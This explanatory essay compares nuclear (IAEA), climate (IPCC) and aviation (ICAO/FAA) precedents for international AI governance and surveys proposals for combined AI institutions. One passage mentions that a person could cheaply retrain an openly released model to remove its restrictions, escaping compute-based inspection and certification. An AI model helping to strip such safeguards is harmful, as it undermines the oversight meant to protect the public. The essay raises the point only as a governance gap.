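# Combining nuclear, climate-science and aviation precedents to govern AI

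## What are a governance precedent and a regime complex?

A governance precedent is an institution or body of rules from another field that someone uses as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). People who want international rules for AI often start with an existing institution. Three precedents come up often: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science; and the aviation safety system of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

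The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the recent interest to spring 2023, when three co-founders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea, and others soon proposed the IPCC and ICAO as models. By Carnegie's account, the search for a single institutional solution had faded less than a year later. People who compare AI with earlier technologies usually conclude that each precedent fits AI only partly. Many then propose a combined design, which assigns jobs modelled on different precedents to one or more AI bodies. A typical version models control of computing power on nuclear inspection, scientific assessment on the IPCC and certification on aviation.

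Borrowing from a precedent is difficult because institutions depend on supporting conditions outside themselves, such as a bargain between states, a material that inspectors can measure, or a market closed to anyone without a certificate. A designer can easily copy the institution without reproducing these conditions. The central question about combined designs is therefore whether they inherit the strengths of their precedents or mainly their gaps.

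### Regimes, functions and overlaps

In international relations, a regime is the whole body of rules and expectations in one area, such as trade. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) follows the political scientist Stephen Krasner in defining a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge". A regime is wider than an organisation. The trade regime includes both the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the principle that a WTO member must treat all other members equally.

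A function is a job that governance must do, such as assessing evidence, setting standards, verifying compliance or enforcing rules. The Carnegie Endowment groups the functions for AI under four headings: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing the benefits, and protecting collective security. One institution can perform several functions. According to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, the agency both promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that states do not divert it to military purposes. Someone who proposes "an IAEA for AI" may want a body that performs only the second function.

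Often several institutions claim authority over the same subject, with no higher authority over them. In professional boxing, for example, four bodies (the WBA, WBC, IBF and WBO) each rank fighters, write rules and name a world champion in every weight class. When Tyson Fury beat Wladimir Klitschko in November 2015, he won the WBA, IBF and WBO titles. Within two weeks the IBF stripped him of its title because he had agreed to a rematch with Klitschko instead of a fight with the IBF's chosen challenger. The WBA and WBO still recognised him as champion. Each body had applied its own rules, and no one had the authority to decide whose rules took precedence.

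The name for this arrangement in world politics is a regime complex: a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in authority over the rest. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, coined the term in 2004 to describe the rules on who owns seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. They found those rules in five separate places, which they called elemental regimes:

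- a convention, known as UPOV, that obliges its members to recognise the rights of plant breeders;
- two agreements negotiated at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization;
- a network of crop research centres with large seed collections;
- the WTO's agreement on intellectual property;
- the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which promotes the sharing of profits from genetic resources.

Suppose a company develops a drug from a rainforest flower. It will rely on the WTO agreement to protect its patent, while the country where the flower grows can ask for a share of the proceeds under the biodiversity convention. Different groups of negotiators wrote the two agreements on different timetables, and no agreed hierarchy determines which one prevails when they conflict.

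Scholars have since argued over which part of the definition matters most. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, emphasize the lack of hierarchy. Within a country, a court, a legislature or an election can eventually settle which of two conflicting rules prevails. International institutions sometimes claim supremacy, as the UN Charter does over other treaties, but others can and do contest the claim. A rival definition, which Cihon and colleagues adopt, requires at least three regimes with overlapping membership and potentially problematic interactions. Alter and Raustiala reply that institutions need not interact, so long as their claims to authority overlap. Their definition suits AI better because many of the institutions governing AI are too new to have interacted much. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial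 Intelligence*, already describe the emerging arrangements for AI as a regime complex because they overlap and have no clearly defined central institution.

An interface is a point in a regime complex where one institution must use another's information, definitions or decisions. Raustiala and Victor expected legal problems to concentrate at the "joints" between elemental regimes, and expected negotiators to respond with savings clauses, which mark where one agreement stops and another begins. In September 2026, for example, the United States, Britain, France and Germany asked the IAEA's board to report Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its treaty obligations, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). It would be the first such report in 20 years. The IAEA can establish a breach, but heavy pressure on the state concerned has to come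 from the Security Council, whose members may see the matter differently.

Forum shopping means choosing, among overlapping institutions, the one most likely to give the result one wants. Alter and Meunier (2007), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, cite governments that picked the election monitors they expected to judge them most favorably. The paper distinguishes this from regime shifting, a slower strategy that aims to change the rules themselves. For instance, developing countries that had lost out on intellectual property at the WTO encouraged the World Health Organization and other bodies to issue statements supporting public health, then used those statements to negotiate exceptions at the WTO. This example suggests that weaker states can also benefit from overlapping institutions.

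### The three main precedents

The IAEA began in 1957, when its founding Statute came into force. In September 2026 its members approved the entry of Timor-Leste, which will be the 182nd member once it deposits its papers, according to a Chinese state television report, 央视新闻's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026). All members sit in a General Conference, and a Board of Governors of 35 states makes many of the important decisions. The agency is best known for its safeguards, which use accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Much of that work rests on a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under it, five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament, the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.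 The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea, whose status is in dispute. The agency and the treaty do not have the same members. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA, according to its *List of Member States*, but have never joined the treaty, while North Korea left the agency in 1994.

Two UN bodies, the Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, set up the IPCC in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. It has 195 member states. Its main product is a large assessment report every five to seven years. Volunteer experts assess published research for the report, and member governments agree on the result. One working group covers the physical science, another impacts and adaptation, and a third ways of limiting climate change. The reports feed into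 the UN climate negotiations, but the panel sets no emission limits and carries out no inspections. Participation is voluntary, as the IPCC pointed out in January 2026 after the US government announced its withdrawal. Dozens of governments met in Bangkok that March without the United States, and Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) describes a budget shortfall as one result of the withdrawal.

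ICAO is a UN agency with 193 member states. The 1944 Chicago Convention established it, and it started work in 1947. It produces international standards and recommended practices for civil aviation, on matters from pilot licensing to the airworthiness of aircraft, but it does not approve aircraft. National or regional authorities do that, among them the FAA, which the US Congress created in 1958, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Their most important task for the AI debate is type certification, in which an authority finds that an aircraft design meets safety requirements before aircraft of that design enter service. An authority can keep an uncertified design out of service, a power that ICAO lacks. "An ICAO for AI" and "an FAA for AI" are therefore quite different proposals, though people sometimes use the two phrases interchangeably.

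Each of these precedents consists of several connected institutions. The IAEA works with a treaty and the Security Council, the IPCC with a climate convention, and ICAO with the authorities that carry out its standards. Anyone who borrows from all three has to decide how much of each group to copy.

### Frontier models, compute and thresholds

An AI model is a program whose abilities come from training, a long process that automatically adjusts the program using large amounts of data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A model can lose this label within months because developers have released better ones.

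Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, and specialised chips supply most of it. It is attractive for governance because chips are physical objects that somebody makes, sells and houses in large buildings. A regulator can therefore hope to count them, as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetical operations, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so puts extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips at full speed would need 10⁶ seconds, a little under twelve days, though chips in real training runs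 fall well short of full speed, so a month is more realistic. The threshold therefore covers projects with access to a large data centre and leaves out nearly everyone else. It doesn't directly measure what a model can do.

### Three things called a patchwork

Critics and supporters alike call the likely future of AI governance a patchwork, and the word covers arrangements that have little in common.

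One way to combine precedents is to create a single new organisation with several borrowed functions. An AI agency could have an inspection department modelled on the IAEA, a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC and a certification office modelled on the FAA. A director or governing council could settle disputes between departments. This is close to what Cihon and colleagues mean by centralisation, in which one umbrella body has authority over an issue. Such an agency would not be a regime complex by itself, because its parts would all answer to the same leadership. However, Alter and Raustiala argue that a new all-embracing institution will almost inevitably overlap with older ones. They point to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took long and difficult negotiations and still left fish stocks and territorial claims partly to other bodies. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues listed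 the UN's labour, telecommunications, shipping and aviation agencies among those already doing some work on AI.

In a planned division of labour, the bodies stay separate, and states agree in advance which institution does which job and what each must hand to the others. This is still a regime complex, because no body commands the rest. The NPT did this on a small scale. Its negotiators needed a body to verify that states kept their commitments, and instead of founding a new inspectorate they gave the task to the IAEA, which had existed for more than a decade. That worked as a division of labour because the treaty named both the agency and the job. A combined design that asks only for "an IPCC, an IAEA and an FAA for AI" does not specify how those bodies would work together.

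Most regime complexes instead arose by unplanned accumulation. States add an institution when existing ones disappoint them, because creating a new body is often easier than reforming an old one. Alter and Raustiala give the example of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which governments set up as a more flexible alternative to the World Health Organization, which had operated since 1948. Institutions for governing AI have accumulated quickly. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 AI governance initiatives launched by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 by national authorities. Nobody planned how these initiatives would fit together, and the Carnegie Endowment expects the regime complex for AI to keep growing through the separate efforts of many actors.

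The boundaries can shift over time. Rival bodies sometimes settle into a stable division of labour, and a plan can break down if states create new forums whenever they dislike the agreed one. The difference still affects what counts as evidence. A combined design is either a single organisation or a planned division of labour, whereas regime complexes have mostly grown by accumulation. Their failures may come from the lack of a plan, which a designer could supply, or from the lack of a common authority above the separate bodies, a problem that a division of labour among equals would share.

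## Why do comparisons conclude that no single precedent fits AI, and does that justify combining several?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Congress that the US government should create an agency to license the development of large AI models. He also wanted safety standards and audits, Quartz reported. The following week *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced systems.

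The founders proposed that any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, should answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit how far a developer deployed a model. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find such projects. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and national governments would still decide questions such as what an AI may say.

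The IAEA does not have several of these powers. National regulators, for example, decide whether a nuclear reactor may operate. Testing a product against safety standards and limiting its release is closer to what an aviation authority does. The proposal therefore already combined nuclear and aviation precedents, although it named only one of them.

António Guterres supported an IAEA-style agency for AI but noted in June 2023 that only member states could create it, SBS reported. Later that month, just over five weeks after OpenAI's post, Afina and Lewis (2023) criticised the idea in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They argued that bomb-makers need special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces, whereas AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses. They also saw no hard scientific evidence at the time that AI threatened human survival. In place of the IAEA,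 they suggested the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for releasing AI products, the IPCC as a model for an international agency, and the International Telecommunication Union as a body that might take on the agency's work.

By 2024 the objection to the nuclear model had broadened into an objection to relying on any single analogy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, listed ten features that AI shares with nuclear weapons and ten that only AI has, and concluded that "no one analogy is complete". They drew on rules for cyberattacks, naval incidents, outer space and biological research. For example, they proposed that the United States and China jointly limit the use of AI in influence operations, just as Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking.

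The nuclear model still appeals to people outside this literature. Altman told an audience in India in February 2026 that the world "may need something like the IAEA", according to Business Report (2026). That September, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for nuclear-style regulation, as reported in Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over more than fifty others. Altman's proposals have broadened, however. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a body that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to AI.

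### How three studies reach the verdict

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer picked these four mainly because influential people already wanted to copy their governance, and also because they differ from one another. The study rates them on four characteristics that affect how governments can control a technology:

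| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The "no" for genetic engineering describes policy around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on restrictions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.

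Vermeer leaves AI's own ratings open, because they depend on how the technology develops, and sketches three scenarios. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that someone can monitor, parts of nuclear governance may suit it. If it poses little risk, governments can leave most rule-making to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering is a better model, because researchers and trusted scientific institutions agreed on limits there. Encryption is mostly a warning, because US export controls failed to stop cryptographic software from spreading, and governments might have similar trouble with openly released AI models.

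The study concludes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them". In practice this means choosing a precedent for each kind of AI rather than combining parts of several in one design. This works only if AI research and development "can effectively be separated" into such kinds, which may be difficult at the frontier. Klyman and Piliero observe that anyone can download many models only one generation behind the best. A capability that only a few rich companies can build one year may be cheap and widely available soon after, which would move it from the nuclear scenario to the genetic-engineering one.

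The choice of characteristics matters too. Vermeer selected ones that at least one of the four historical technologies has, so the table omits any trait unique to AI. The description that points towards nuclear governance also fits self-driving vehicles, as Vermeer acknowledges in a footnote, but few people would want an agency like the IAEA to regulate them.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) divides the problem by function instead. The company invited outside experts to a workshop in October 2023 and published their case studies of ICAO, the IAEA, the IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN and several financial bodies. In the foreword, Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton write that people should worry less about which institution is the best analogy and more about which functions AI needs. The volume names four: monitoring and managing global risks, setting common standards,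 building scientific consensus, and widening access to the technology. Each institution supplies a model for at least one of these functions, and the IAEA for three, so it matters little that none resembles AI governance as a whole.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells AI services around the world, and compatible national rules, one of the volume's three goals, would lower its compliance costs. The volume also favours licensing companies that supply compute. Microsoft would need a licence too, but smaller rivals might find one harder to afford.

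The case studies are still useful because they show how much each institution relies on others. ICAO audits safety, but its member states decide whether to shut another country's airlines out of their markets. The IAEA relies on the Security Council to act on breaches, and on a bargain in which states accept safeguards in return for technical help. The IPCC works best when questions from the UN climate convention direct its research. These dependencies make it harder to assume that a designer can move a function from one institution to another.

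*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the broadest of the three studies, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The conclusion that the nuclear precedent fits only partly comes mainly from the works on institutions. These tend to describe some of the IAEA's functions as useful but list obstacles to copying it, including its own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, and the leading role of private companies. They also note that no event has united governments on AI as Hiroshima did on nuclear weapons. Many conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake, and several propose hybrids.

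The works on domestic safety are more optimistic and suggest that national regulators can adapt proven methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as incident reporting and requiring developers to show that risks stay below a set level. The case against borrowing from a single field is therefore weaker for national regulation than for an international agency.

### How informative is the verdict?

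When several studies agree that no precedent fits AI, their agreement may be weak evidence about AI, because they would probably have agreed anyway. Suppose analysts compare AI with five precedents on ten independent dimensions, such as cost, physical form and military use, and each precedent matches AI on each dimension with probability 0.7. The probability that a given precedent matches on all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and the probability that none of the five does is (1 − 0.028)⁵, or about 87%. The analysts would therefore probably conclude that every precedent fits only partly, even though each matches AI on seven dimensions out of ten on average. With twenty dimensions, the probability of that conclusion would be above 99%.

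The same assumptions make a combination look good almost automatically. The probability that at least one of the five precedents matches AI on a given dimension is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The probability that all ten dimensions have at least one match is about 98%. An analyst who fills in a comparison table will therefore usually find that no single precedent fits AI, but that together the precedents match it on every dimension. Neither finding shows that anyone could extract the matching parts and make them work together.

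The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is a simplification, because characteristics tend to cluster. Klyman and Piliero count decentralisation, open availability, private leadership and falling cost as four differences between AI and nuclear weapons, but a technology with one of these is likely to have the others. If the ten dimensions formed three independent clusters, and a precedent matched either everything in a cluster or nothing, it would match AI completely with probability 0.7³, or 34%. The probability that none of five precedents matched completely would then fall to 12%, so a finding that all of them fit only partly would be more surprising and more informative.

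Precedents can also all fail for the same reason. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. If none of the precedents compared had to govern such a technology, none can fit AI completely, and a combination of them would have the same gap. The 98% figure would then no longer hold.

The calculation also gives every dimension equal weight. A difference in price between chips and uranium may not matter to an inspectorate, but an inspectorate cannot work if its inspectors have nothing to measure. The conclusion that no single precedent fits becomes useful once it specifies which characteristic is missing and which function depends on it. Vermeer does this in one case, arguing that nuclear governance would have limited application to AI if AI had no physical assets comparable to those nuclear inspectors monitor.

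### From "none fits" to "combine the parts"

Someone who argues that no precedent fits, and that governments should therefore combine the parts that do, needs four further premises:

- Designers can separate the parts from their original setting.
- Each part works without the features that AI lacks.
- Together the parts cover the problem.
- The parts can exchange the information and decisions they need.

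If any one of these is false, the conclusion does not follow. In the case of separation, if a designer copies the IAEA's inspection department but leaves out the bargain, few states will have a reason to admit the inspectors.

Even with a bargain in place, a borrowed method may depend on a feature that AI lacks. Afina and Lewis emphasise that nuclear inspectors can uncover secret work from minute traces of material. A copied AI model leaves no such traces, so an AI inspectorate would have to monitor something else, most likely chips. Comparing the two technologies can suggest this substitute but cannot show that it would work.

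Institutions that each do their own job can still leave a gap between them. Suppose an inspectorate monitors large training runs, a certification office examines products before release, and a panel reviews published research. Someone could download a certified, openly released model and remove its restrictions by retraining it on dangerous data, a process Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and inexpensive. The retraining would use too little compute for the inspectors to notice, and the person would not ask for a new certificate. The panel might describe the problem in its next assessment, perhaps years later.

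The combined institutions would also have to define their terms the same way. Microsoft noted in 2024 that the United States and the European Union had already chosen different compute thresholds. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. If an international inspectorate used the higher figure and a certification office used the lower one, the inspectors would give the office no information about models between the two thresholds, which the office would still have to examine.

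The argument needs all four premises to be true, which makes it weaker than it may appear. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These numbers, too, are only illustrative, and the premises may hold for some sets of precedents and fail for others. Anyone who proposes a combined design therefore has to defend the premises for the particular parts it uses. A successful defense would show that the design could work, but a simpler one might still work better.

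### Other conclusions from the same evidence

A simpler option is to adapt a single precedent. A poor match on many dimensions does not matter if the function designers want depends on only a few of them. Hatz describes one example, "NPT+", in which Emery-Xu and colleagues adapt the Non-Proliferation Treaty by allowing a limited spread of advanced AI and adding norms for its use and a system for sharing its benefits. A design with one source should have fewer interfaces than a combination, but it may keep the original's faults. Critics have long objected that the nuclear regime divides the world into privileged states and everyone else.

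Designers can instead begin with AI's own features. Horowitz (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argues that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. A designer might start from the fact that the same model can help a chemist find a drug and help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and ask what rule could deal with both uses. The resulting rule might suit AI better than any borrowed institution, but it would have no record to learn from, and wanting such a record is a large part of why people look for precedents.

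Precedents can also be used only as warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works that Hatz reviews, infer that rivals will not regard AI rules as fair if those rules lock in one country's lead. This lesson can apply even if AI has nothing technical in common with uranium.

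Using precedents as warnings is part of Hatz's wider argument that a poorly fitting comparison can still teach something. Nuclear strategy provides concepts that others can adapt. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because their rivals could attack the infrastructure they need. Early plans for international control of the atom also make it easier to discuss ambitious plans for AI, because serious people once considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. And if a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to understand why.

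In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear launch, while some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Gibbons similarly compares the president's authority with that of company heads who decide whether to release powerful AI models. The worry about giving one person so much power applies to both the president and company heads, although a model does harm only later and through the people who misuse it.

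There are two reasons to discount this defence a little. Hatz included only works that set out to draw insights from the nuclear field, and a writer who thought the comparison worthless would seldom have written one. A bad comparison can also do harm. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. But the defence seems right about concepts and warnings, which readers can judge on their merits. It offers much less support for combined designs, because Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires closer similarity, and a combined design involves several such transfers.

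Comparisons between technologies also tend to assume that an institution's rules followed from the nature of the technology it governed. Klyman and Piliero, for example, write that there are "hard lines" between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology and none for AI. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, disagrees in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, finding that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where the line lay, and that governments and experts drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. AI's lack of a clear line today may therefore be less of an obstacle than it seems, though negotiating one would take time. After the Second World War, governments took more than a decade to build the first international nuclear authority.

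Röhrlich also points out that governments adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones available. President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the IAEA served several American aims besides safety, including leadership in civilian nuclear technology and a better public image for the atom. Anyone who borrows the safeguards is therefore borrowing a compromise between particular governments. ICAO's standards and the IPCC's procedures also depend on agreement among states. Combining the most attractive parts of the three institutions may therefore produce a collection of old compromises, which today's governments would still need their own reasons to accept.

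## Which combinations have been proposed, and who would do what?

Five combined designs published between 2023 and 2025 all include a scientific panel on AI. They differ much more over who would check that countries follow the rules and who would act when a country or company broke them.

### Which functions attract proposals

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them into seven models by purpose: scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits.

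Enforcement attracts the most proposals. Maas and Villalobos describe more than a dozen, many of them versions of an "IAEA for AI". Turchin and colleagues wanted an agency so powerful that they compared it to a world government. About ten proposals are for joint research, several of them modeled on CERN. About half a dozen are for scientific panels, and two are for emergency response.

A low count can mean that people would rather use an existing institution, since the survey deals mainly with proposals for new ones. Most writers who want political agreement on AI, for example, would put the subject on the agenda of the G20 or a similar forum. Emergency response looks more like a real gap. In their 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on a regime complex for AI, Klein and Patrick thought a system for responding to AI crises might be the more feasible kind of security cooperation in the short term.

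Maas and Villalobos sort proposals by function, which also splits up combined designs. The four institutions that Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* appear under five of the seven models, and the three regimes that Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) recommend in *The AI Power Paradox* appear under three. The survey therefore covers the proposed parts but seldom how anyone would connect them. Maas and Villalobos leave that question to future research, and conclude that most proposals are vague about the features their institutions would need.

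Two proposals in the survey do connect their parts. Gutierrez would create one organisation that borrows from the IPCC, Interpol and the WTO. Member states would decide by supermajority, with advice from a board of experts. A secretariat could issue alerts, similar to Interpol's red notices, about dangerous AI systems, and developers could contest an alert before an arbitration board. Whitfield would start with a UN convention on AI, then add a protocol with the first enforceable rules. An inspectorate would concentrate on military AI, and a scientific panel would advise the convention's members, much as the IPCC informs the climate talks. Both proposals specify who receives the experts' advice, which the better-known designs often leave open.

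### Three regimes and four institutions

Ian Bremmer founded the political-risk firm Eurasia Group. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and in 2023 was running another AI company, Inflection AI. They argue that governments neither understand nor control AI, so technology companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements, although states would keep a final veto. On this basis they propose at least three regimes.

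Bremmer and Suleyman propose a scientific panel like the IPCC that would regularly assess the state of AI, its risks and possible technical policies. According to Eurasia Group's summary, the UN would convene the panel. Another regime, mainly for the United States and China, would apply the monitoring methods of arms control to advanced chips and data centres. A third party would propose and police the limits, but Bremmer and Suleyman do not say who.

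The last regime is a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would try to prevent AI crises and respond to any that occurred. Its precedent is the Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate responses. National regulators and international standard-setters would support the AI board, which would also deal directly with the largest companies. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

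Bremmer and Suleyman say that the panel's reports would inform negotiations. They don't say whether the board would have to act on a report that, for example, a new, freely downloadable model could help someone design a pathogen, or who would decide if Washington and Beijing disagreed. This omission is awkward because they also argue that AI spreads so easily that its governance "can have no gaps". All three regimes would need the support of every major AI power and company, but they say the American and Chinese governments both see AI as a contest that only one of them can win.

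Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, began with functions instead of institutions. They identified eight functions and grouped them into four possible bodies:

- A Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the IPCC, would seek agreement among experts on AI's risks and opportunities. Governments would set it up, and scientists would dominate its working groups.
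- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Governments could run it alone or with companies and civil society.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that could not otherwise get it. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, like the vaccine alliance Gavi.
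- An AI Safety Project, similar to CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models so that they could work on making AI safer.

In a table that matches functions to goals, Ho and colleagues rate monitoring and the control of inputs such as chips as useful for managing rivalry between states, but only "maybe" useful for making AI development safe. They expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder for governments to agree to.

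The proposed enforcement methods rely on markets. Countries could refuse to import AI from places that the Governance Organization had not certified, much as they can already shut out foreign airlines. They could also make access to computing power, or to the Collaborative's AI, depend on taking part. Using access to the Collaborative's AI this way would connect two of the four bodies, since the Collaborative would supply the reward for following the Governance Organization's rules.

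The same connection creates a conflict. The Collaborative's AI must be powerful to be an attractive reward, but powerful general-purpose AI is what the Governance Organization would want to keep away from dangerous users. Ho and colleagues suggest admitting only states that accept the rules, or excluding those likely to use AI for hostile purposes. But an excluded country may be the one whose AI projects most need monitoring, and excluding it would protect the Collaborative's models without ensuring that anyone monitors those projects.

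Ho and colleagues also consider merging some of the bodies. The Commission could do its own research and so take over the Safety Project's work, or the Collaborative could absorb the Safety Project. They do not claim that their grouping is the best one, and they leave open whether new or existing organisations should do each job. The paper is therefore closer to a list of options than a finished design. It would be unfair to criticise it for missing details, but a government would have to make most of the difficult decisions itself before adopting it.

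### Designs that start from existing institutions

Klein and Patrick doubt that anyone could plan the whole system, so they advise policymakers on how to steer its growth. Their most immediate priority is scientific assessment. In 2023 governments commissioned an international report on the state of AI science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Klein and Patrick would turn that project into a permanent body, which would also keep a register of new civilian AI research so that governments would not have to wait for the next report.

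Under one proposal, existing bodies would write AI standards for their own fields, rather than a single agency like the International Civil Aviation Organization, because AI has uses in every part of the economy. The World Health Organization, for instance, has begun work on AI in health. Countries could report on their own compliance and review each other's, as they already do with human rights at the UN.

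A smaller group of democracies could adopt stricter rules and rate other countries against them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, works this way. Although it is an informal body, private banks tend to do less business with countries on its blacklist. Klein and Patrick suggest that ratings for AI could discourage companies from investing in countries with low standards. However, they also warn that companies may move to such countries because the rules there are lax. A bad rating would then attract companies, unless customers, investors or other governments punished those that moved.

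One proposal for sharing the benefits of AI is to find a middle way between two precedents. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for programmes that the receiving countries design themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, but only under safeguards. The NPT's strict conditions worked partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so buyers had no supplier with looser conditions. If Western countries attached strict conditions to AI today, buyers could turn to China.

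Collective security is the hardest function in their scheme. They see little chance of a treaty-based AI agency in the short term, and suggest voluntary codes of conduct, exchanges of information about military AI, and chip export controls similar to the nuclear export controls that 48 countries coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Klein and Patrick concede that a regime complex has two drawbacks. First, without an authoritative institution or even a coordinator, the separate bodies may contradict or duplicate one another and leave gaps. To address this, they propose that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. Second, dissatisfied governments can resort to forum shopping or set up rival bodies. In response, they recommend including more countries in some discussions, and they approve of Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

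Neither remedy looks strong enough. Klein and Patrick observe that the G7, the G20, UNESCO, the Chinese foreign ministry and others already endorse almost identical principles, using words such as "trustworthy" and "human-centered", while their rules diverge. More shared principles would not help an inspector and a regulator who disagreed about which models to examine. Inviting China to summits is also hard to reconcile with the plan for a democratic club with its own standards. Klein and Patrick admit that rival groups such as the BRICS countries might copy the idea.

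The UN's approach was to add a few missing pieces to the institutions that already exist. The Secretary-General appointed an advisory body of 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity. Its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus, so not every member agreed with every point. It contains seven recommendations, which the UN groups under four aims:

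- for common understanding, an international scientific panel;
- for common ground, a policy dialogue between governments and an exchange for AI standards;
- for common benefits, a network to develop countries' skills, a global fund and a framework for data;
- for coherent effort, an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The office is meant to coordinate the other parts. A draft UN presentation calls the UN an "enabling connector" and places the recommendations alongside the work of the OECD, the G7, the G20 and standards organisations. A connector can arrange meetings and share information, but it cannot order the G7 to change a standard, and governments would still make the decisions.

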